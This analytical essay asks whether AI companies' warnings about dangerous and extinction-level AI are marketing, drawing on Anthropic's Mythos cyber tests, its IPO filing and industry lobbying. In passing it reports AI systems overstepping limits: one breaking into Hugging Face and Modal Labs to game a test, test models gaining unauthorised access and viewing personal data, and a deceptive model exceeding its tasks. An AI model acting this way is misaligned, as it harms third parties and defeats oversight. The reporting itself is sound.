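These comparisons suggest that an AI company has reason to exaggerate some dangers and play down others. It might overstate its model's ability to break into computers, because that ability is impressive and the company can help customers defend against it. It might say little about harm to children who use its chatbot, because that harm impresses nobody and invites lawsuits. It is harder to tell whether the company would exaggerate the risk of extinction, which implies that its product is enormously powerful but is also the best argument for banning it.

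### Chosen cases and prevented disasters

Five well-known cases cannot show how often people with something to sell are right. People remember the missile gap because the mistake was so large and the ozone treaty because it worked so well. A different selection of cases could have given a different impression.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, came closer to a sample. They collected 88 cases in health and environmental policy that critics had called needless regulation, and checked each against the scientific evidence. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases where the critics had overlooked some other risk. Only four were genuine false alarms: an American swine flu scare, a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin and food irradiation.

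This is good evidence that critics call too many warnings false. It does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints, not warnings. They also counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and there was high confidence that the feared risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong and frightened many parents, but it does not count as a false alarm because no government stopped the vaccinations.

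Successful prevention makes such counts harder, because the harm that would have shown it was needed never happens. The European Environment Agency says that the costs of preventing harm are usually visible and immediate, while the costs of failing to act come later and are harder to assign to anyone. A politician who pays to prevent a disaster cannot show voters the disaster that the money prevented.

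Sometimes people can still tell whether the danger was exaggerated or the protection worked. Satellites made it possible to count the Soviet missiles directly, so nobody had to guess what would have happened without the Minuteman. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu among soldiers at one army base, the American government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population of about 200 million. The programme ran into trouble and reached only 40 million people. No epidemic came, and the vaccine can hardly have prevented one, since four-fifths of the country had not received it.

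A danger to all of humanity offers no such untreated group for comparison, because there is only one world. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, some people will credit the restrictions and others will say there was never any danger, as happened with the year 2000 computer problem. The best evidence would again have to come from examining the systems beforehand, as engineers could do with the chips.

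## What did outside tests find when companies called a model dangerous?

Outsiders can sometimes test whether an AI model has the dangerous skill its maker describes. They had little chance to do so with GPT-2, which sceptics still bring up when an AI company holds a model back.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several paragraphs that looked human-written, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one, but many headlines called the model too dangerous to release.

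Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so by the end the delay was holding back only a very small gain in credibility.

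The GPT-2 episode is evidence that a company can misjudge how dangerous a new model is, and that outsiders will struggle to correct the mistake while only the company and a few partners have the model. It doesn't refute OpenAI's warning, which was only that misuse was possible, because a few months without a disaster can't rule that out. Sceptics like the story because it is simple to tell: a company called its model dangerous, everyone got the model, and no disaster followed. They can also link it to Anthropic, since Amodei helped to create GPT-2 before he left OpenAI.

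### Anthropic's claims about Mythos

Anthropic gave a more specific warning on 7 April 2026, when it said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under the project, eleven partners, including Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. After that they would pay, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* puts the likely price at five times that of Anthropic's Opus models.

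The software developer Simon Willison supported the restricted release in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The technical case for it came from Anthropic's own security researchers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked two models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times.

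More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unrepaired, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes, short codes computed from the documents that describe the flaws. Anyone who later receives a document can recompute its code and confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April, so the company cannot invent discoveries afterwards. But until a document is released, outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw it describes is serious, or even real.

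Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools. She also said that withholding the model kept experts from validating the company's claims. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post, adds that the 244-page report on the model contains no count of the flaws. The false-positive rate matters because a person has to check each flagged flaw. A tool that flags 10,000 flaws is impressive if 9,000 are real, but if only 900 are, people will spend most of their time checking false alarms.

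Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on only 198 manual reviews. Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those reviews. But Anthropic sent them the flaws that looked most severe, so the result might not hold for the rest. If the sample had been random, 198 reviews would have been enough, since chance would rarely shift such a figure by more than about four percentage points.

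### The missing numbers

Anthropic published error rates over the following months. According to its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and that severe. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities from its models by 2 November and confirmed 94.2%.

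So most of the alarms were real, which answers one of Khlaaf's complaints, though Anthropic hired the firms that checked them. The firms also counted a flaw as real even if the people who maintain the software were unlikely to fix it. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings that the firms had not checked.

The severity ratings held up less well. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines findings that both Anthropic's model, Mythos, and the maintainers had rated. Mythos rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic had therefore exaggerated how bad the flaws were, but not wildly. In May, Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and if 62.4% of those ratings were right,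 nearly 3,900 of the flaws were severe.

Repairs are stronger evidence than reviews, because maintainers have no stake in Anthropic's reputation and don't like to waste time. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Repairs came slowly elsewhere. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs.

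About two months earlier, Garrity had noticed that Anthropic's ledger listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate (247) than as fixed (202), while its dashboard showed 421 fixes. He suspected that nobody had checked the records properly. Anthropic says few flaws have been repaired because repairs take human work, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Both explanations may be right. The 629 repairs are best read as a minimum for the number of real flaws, since a flaw that a volunteer hasn't fixed yet may still be real.

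Mythos did worst on curl, a tool for transferring data whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that only one of the five flaws Mythos reported was a real security flaw, and that it was minor. He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl still had flaws to find, however. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a later community effort found 18 more of low or medium severity, one of them 25 years old.

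### What the British government's testers found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body with no model to sell, ran its own tests of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a test system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete a challenge at this level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it expected would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

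These results count against *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, in which Newport suggested from early tests that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. Anthropic did not design the simulation, but the target was easy. It had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute had also given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once inside their networks, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

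OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos within a month. It finished the same simulation in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference between its two successes and Mythos' three could easily be luck. On the expert challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

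Later in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the company simulation in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 now finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts both models well ahead of that trend but does not establish by how much, because the institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all of them.

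Some of the argument about hype came from people comparing different versions of Mythos. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the early version was close to GPT-5.5, but that the Glasswing partners received a stronger one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the stronger version was seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% chance that the true figure was between three and thirteen) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

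Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their average for 2025, but Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing to look for them. A company that spends much more on searching will find more flaws even with last year's model. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He may be right about finding flaws on a fixed budget, but Mythos was clearly better at exploiting them. According to The Decoder, the security firm XBOW found that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well for less money.

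OpenAI caught up quickly, which suggests that Anthropic brought the danger forward by weeks rather than years, because OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 well before April. OpenAI's speed also means that if Anthropic hoped to sell protection nobody else could offer, it had very little time to do so.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Access to such models widened during the year. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that these made the model refuse nearly every cybersecurity question in one outside company's tests. Such refusals protect the public from the model's hacking skills, but they also keep independent testers from measuring those skills. In October Anthropic let security professionals apply for less restricted access to its strongest models.

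On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

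AI had made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers had combined software meant for testing defences with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

Anthropic had warned in April that AI could make attacks more frequent and more destructive. The rise in attacks supports the warning about frequency. It does not show that attackers were using a skill like Mythos's for finding new flaws, since they did not need new flaws. Glasswing's repairs may have denied them some, or old flaws may have been easier to use. As with the year 2000 problem, the absence of a worse outcome fits either explanation. The NCSC's main advice was to get basic security right, which does not require buying access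 to an AI model.

### A claim that the public cannot check

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The companies did not name any affected method, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish how they found the weaknesses. Ordinary readers therefore have even less evidence for judging this claim than they had with Mythos.

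The companies had told the US government first, however. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A government's mathematicians can check such a claim in private, but the public then has to trust the agencies instead of the companies. The government's announcement was also not completely independent of the companies', because they had consulted officials on what to disclose and when. A security agency may also gain from a larger threat, as the US Air Force did from the missile gap. Still, an agency would be unlikely to announce a false weakness in its own country's communications to help two companies sell chatbots.

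The statement also fits poorly with the idea that the companies were selling fear. It said there was no immediate threat to the public, whereas an NSA notice of 2 December, quoted in The Rupture Brief, had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The recommended remedy was to switch to newer federal standards, which neither company owns. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. They did, however, publicize that their unreleased models could do remarkable mathematics.

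### From a dangerous skill to extinction

Tests like these are mainly evidence about the falsity version of the marketing claim, and only for the skill they measure. That version is wrong about the central claim for Mythos, that it was far better than its predecessors at breaking into software, but has some merit for the claims about severity. The benefit version still holds, because a good result from a government laboratory is probably better advertising than anything a company can write about itself. The tests are weak evidence about sincerity, though a company that knew its claim was false would be taking a risk by letting a government check it. They do not measure distraction, but break-ins are a present harm, so a warning about them can hardly change the subject to the distant future.

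Anthropic has earned some trust for its claims about what its models can do. That trust doesn't automatically extend to its forecasts of extinction, because no outside laboratory has checked a forecast of that kind against the result. Besides skill at hacking, an AI that threatened humanity on its own initiative would need to pursue goals that people hadn't given it and resist their attempts to stop it. Mythos attacked the simulated company because the testers told it to, so an obedient model with the same skill would have done equally well.

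## Do AI companies behave as the marketing claim predicts?

Outsiders could test whether Mythos was good at breaking into software, but they have no such test for an executive's motives. They can, however, work out how AI companies would behave if warnings of extinction were mainly a sales technique, and compare this with the record. If the marketing claim is right:

- the people who profit most from AI should warn the most;
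- warnings should increase when a company is raising money;
- companies should ask for rules that hurt their rivals;
- warnings should stop where they would cost the company something.

A sincere company might also do some of these things, so a prediction that comes true supports the marketing claim only if a sincere company would probably have behaved differently.

### Do the people who profit most warn the most?

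Until the end of 2024, most AI companies played down the danger. By then, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms worth more than $1 trillion each. The market value of Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years since the release of ChatGPT. If talk of extinction was good for business, the heads of these nine firms had a strong incentive to warn of it, but only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI might wipe out humanity.

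Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, which he compared to a microwave oven. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with human-level abilities. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seems to have thought that warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

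Sceptics can reply that these are the wrong executives to look at. Microsoft and Nvidia had large profits to show investors, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money and had to persuade investors that they would transform the world. The heads of those two companies and of Google DeepMind had said that AI could lead to extinction. But if warnings attract investors, these leaders should have kept warning as their companies grew and needed more and more money.

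Altman's tone softened instead. In June 2015, while helping to found OpenAI, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go with AI, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". When he returned to the risks in January 2026, he still distanced himself from "doomerism", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026).

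Altman may have changed his mind, or investors, lawyers and regulators may have made it riskier for him to speak frankly. He may also have used fear to attract money and staff when OpenAI was a small non-profit devoted to safe AI, then stopped when he had products to sell. That version of the marketing claim fits his record up to 2024 fairly well, but it implies that fear had stopped being useful to OpenAI by then.

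The warnings became louder again in 2026. That summer an AI system, acting autonomously, broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, two companies that serve AI developers, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in rattled Altman, who said that developers might have to "pace" AI to give society time to prepare. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

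Anthropic was already worth $965 billion, so one of the companies with the most to gain was now among those warning most loudly. This fits the prediction better than the 2024 record does, but the break-in would have alarmed sincere executives too. The signatories also included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, whose chief executive had spent years dismissing such fears.

### Do warnings increase when a company is raising money?

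In 2026 Anthropic was raising money while it issued warnings about AI. In May it raised $65 billion from private investors. On 1 June it announced that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares (Anthropic, 2026). A few days later its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argued in a post that AI systems might soon design their own successors. Quartz (2026) reports that the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake. An academic at Trinity dismissed the warning as a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026).

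On 12 September, Amodei and Altman both called for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Anthropic published its prospectus six weeks later.

Anthropic was raising money or preparing to do so from May to November, so the timing of a warning would have looked suspicious in any of those months. To test whether fundraising leads to warnings, we would have to compare them with months when the company wasn't looking for money, and there were few of those in 2026. Anthropic's statements to its investors are better evidence than the timing.

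Anthropic's pitch to investors was mostly hopeful. In the company's investor video, Amodei said that humanity could create "an age of miracles" if it handled AI well, and that the company had to manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The prospectus also opens with benefits, including faster economic growth and cures for major diseases. About 94 pages of risks follow, in which Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

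### Why a prospectus contains so many warnings

A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company really fears. American law lets people who buy newly issued shares sue the company if its prospectus left out an important fact, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. If a company sells $81 billion of shares and an AI accident then cuts their value by 40%, the buyers lose about $32 billion, and their lawyers will search the prospectus for a danger the company failed to mention. An extra page of warnings costs almost nothing by comparison, and hardly anyone sues over a warning that proved unnecessary.

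Long lists of risks are normal in IPO filings, Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the count is 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that is not accused of using existential risk as marketing.

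The law does not fully explain such warnings, though. In Lim (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, the wealth manager Kenneth Goh says he cannot recall another major American prospectus warning that the company's own product could pose existential risks to humanity. SpaceX, which makes the AI model Grok, had gone public four months earlier. If Goh's memory is right, its prospectus had no such warning, so an AI developer can sell shares without one.

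Anthropic had less choice than SpaceX about disclosing the risk of extinction, because its own staff had already discussed it in public. In September one of its scientists had put the chance above 10%, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would word the risk. If the prospectus had left it out, disappointed investors could easily have quoted those public statements in court. The prospectus may also have affected what the company said later. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, suggests that Amodei could hardly deny the danger when Jacob Coxon resigned over it, because the company had already admitted it in its draft prospectus.

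The State of AI, a news site, argues that for five years Anthropic had little to lose by discussing existential risk, because doing so set it apart from competitors. In a prospectus, the company is legally responsible for what it says. That makes an outright lie less likely but does little to discourage exaggeration, because the law punishes omissions much more than excessive caution.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" in its S-1 filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The filing's main sentence on the subject, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), supports him. It begins "Concerns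 have been raised" and describes existential risks that advanced AI could pose if developers do not use appropriate safeguards. Amodei is much blunter and puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

If Anthropic had believed fear would sell its shares, it could have put that estimate on the first page. Instead, it opened with cures for disease and left extinction to the legal disclosures that investors expect. This counts against the prediction, at least for the sale of shares. Some of the other disclosures were also more awkward than impressive. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that one had looked at somebody's personal information.

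### How investors reacted

Anthropic's share sale succeeded despite its warnings of existential risk. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The shares closed at $97.17 the next day, their first day of trading, up 17%, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A week earlier, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that the founders were selling $1.75 billion of their own shares. People who had warned of extinction therefore made a great deal of money, but that does not mean the warnings raised the price.

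Investors had little reason to react to the risk of extinction. If AI kills everyone, people with savings accounts lose their money just as Anthropic's shareholders do, so the risk is no reason to choose a savings account over the shares. Smaller dangers should lower the share price, such as an accident that leads to lawsuits or a government halting the technology. The high price suggests that buyers thought these dangers were unlikely or expected enormous profits if they were avoided.

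Some analysts thought the warnings would help. Lim quotes James Ooi, a market strategist, who expected the disclosures to do more good than harm in the long run because they showed that managers were aware of the risks. Sceptics make the same point when they say that warnings make a company look like a careful guardian. In the short run, however, analysts thought investors might demand a higher return from AI companies to make up for the danger. Nobody can tell which effect was larger, because the sale can't be repeated without the warnings.

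### Gravestones during the World Cup

Anthropic did use fear in a television advertisement, shown during a World Cup quarter-final in July 2026. According to Landymore, it opens with a burning house and surveillance footage in which software scans the faces in a crowd. A voice then asks who will hit the brakes if we need to, and the ad cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The questions become more hopeful about halfway through, and the slogan is "There's hope in hard questions". Anthropic invited people to send in their own questions and promised to report publicly on what it was doing about them.

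As a fear appeal, the advert offers little remedy, since viewers learn only that Anthropic worries about the same things. Many were not reassured. One widely shared post mocked the company for showing half a second of gravestones in answer to the question of how to stop a dangerous superintelligence, and Altman wrote that he had thought the advert was satire. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* objects that the advert's message clashes with how the public sees AI.

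Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that a company harms its brand by raising the subject of danger, even when it does so to talk about safety. By the 1930s, she writes, airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their adverts, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

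Pan Am's case is weak support for the argument, because a bombing would have ruined an airline's reputation whatever its adverts said. The older taboo is better evidence, since competing airlines all decided that passengers did not want to hear about danger. Gioino also cites a recent Gallup poll in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good.

Amodei denied in August that warnings were the main cause of this mood. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he blames decades of distrust in companies, governments and the technology industry, and says that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the polls do not show why people distrust AI, so they cannot refute it.

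The effect on sales may also depend on the customer. Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic's focus on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. A bank that fears a data leak may pay more for a careful supplier, while a student choosing a chatbot may find warnings of extinction depressing. If so, Anthropic could gain business by emphasizing safety even if those warnings hurt the industry's reputation.

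### Do companies seek rules that hurt their rivals?

OpenAI's record on regulation looks inconsistent. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which applied mainly to the largest developers. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Its behaviour is consistent with that view, but also with supporting regulation in general while opposing specific bills that would bind it.

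Lansing writes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed a much weaker law, SB 53, but Anthropic's position on SB 1047 was more complicated. In July 2024 it asked for large changes, including removing a proposed state agency and penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet led to harm. After the legislature made many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted to keep out smaller competitors would have had reason to want the agency, but weakening the bill also saved Anthropic trouble.

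SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so harming them would make no sense.

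The exemption answers the complaint about start-ups well, but it answers the broader charge of regulatory capture less well. Anthropic had already published a safety plan, so the law required little that it wasn't already doing. But complying would have cost Google and OpenAI little too, so Anthropic gained no great advantage over its main rivals.

In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. By October 2026 Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. Lansing, citing Politico, writes that the bill would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing sees this as an attempt by the company to keep control of regulation. Such a power would first affect the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, but it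 could be harder on developers who publish their models for anyone to run, because they cannot withdraw a model after its release.

Anthropic also told investors that the rules it supports could slow its growth "relative to competitors". This may reflect lawyers' habit of listing every possible risk, but a company that expected those rules to cripple its rivals would have to be careful about telling investors the opposite.

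The industry's political spending is hard to reconcile with the prediction that AI companies share a plan to obtain regulation through fear. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. The prediction therefore fails for the industry as a whole. For Anthropic the evidence is mixed, because it has asked for rules that bind itself but has also helped to write them.

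### Do warnings stop where they would cost something?

Anthropic has lost some political goodwill because of its warnings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors it might face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Trump had already attacked Amodei in September, mockingly calling him a "perfect little angel". Anthropic said it would keep speaking out about AI policy. A company that used warnings only to make money would have had a reason to stop, unless it thought the publicity was worth more than the president's favour.

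The company's most expensive quarrel with the government, however, was over how the Defense Department could use its models. According to Nolan, Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use, because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The case was still in court when Anthropic sold its shares. The dispute is evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for a principle, but since the principle concerned what customers may do with AI, it is little evidence of whether Amodei believes that AI could kill everyone.

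OpenAI has also accepted delays. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause the training of its own models. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than expected and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

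OpenAI did delay the model while racing its competitors. But customers do not want a deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions, so a company with no fear of extinction might also have held it back. The delay would be stronger evidence that OpenAI believes its warnings if it had withheld a model that was safe enough to please customers.

### Asking for a brake while accelerating

None of the leading companies has stopped building more powerful AI, as critics of "Pacing the Frontier" immediately noticed. The AI Daily Brief lists their objections, which included regulatory capture, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

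A sincere company might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose two rival companies would each make $100 billion if both race and $80 billion if both slow down. If only one slows down, it makes $10 billion and its rival makes $150 billion. A company that cares only about profit will race whatever its rival does. It will also reject a binding agreement to slow down, because it would make $80 billion with one and $100 billion without.

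Now suppose a company fears extinction and regards the extra safety from a joint slowdown as worth another $50 billion. It would gladly sign the agreement, because $130 billion is better than $100 billion. But it would still not slow down alone, because it would fall behind while its rival built the dangerous system anyway. So the refusal to stop alone is weak evidence of insincerity, and support for a binding agreement is better evidence of belief. (It is not conclusive, since a company that has fallen behind may want an agreement that holds its rivals back. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the months before it filed its prospectus.)

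By this standard the companies' statements in 2026 were weak. In June Anthropic asked for the option to slow down, and the July statement asked for tools in case a slowdown became necessary. Neither committed anyone to slow down by a certain date or at a certain level of danger. The September appeals went further, but Cheng (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the larger steps only if the whole industry does.

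Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In June, Clark had wanted a brake for this kind of self-improvement. A sincere company caught in a race might well act this way, but so might a company that had learned it could give frightening warnings without having to slow down.

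## Who warns without a product to sell, and who profits from dismissing the warnings?

People who warn from outside the AI companies are easier to judge than the companies' leaders, though few of them have nothing at stake.

### Scientists outside the companies

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 after ten years. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. That explanation assumes frank warnings could hurt an AI company, whereas sceptics say warnings help AI companies. He probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have, because he was 75 and felt too old for detailed technical work. He had also invested in Cohere, an AI start-up.

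Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He kept his professorship in Montreal when he began to warn of extinction in 2023. In 2025 he founded LawZero with about $30 million from donors. It is a non-profit that tries to build AI with no goals of its own. Bengio therefore does offer protection against the danger he describes, but LawZero has no shareholders who could profit from it.

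Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback while he worked at OpenAI. He left in 2021 for safety research at a non-profit and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, so he gave up whatever he would have earned by staying. He has warned for years of a serious risk that AI will take over. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well even when they don't help people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

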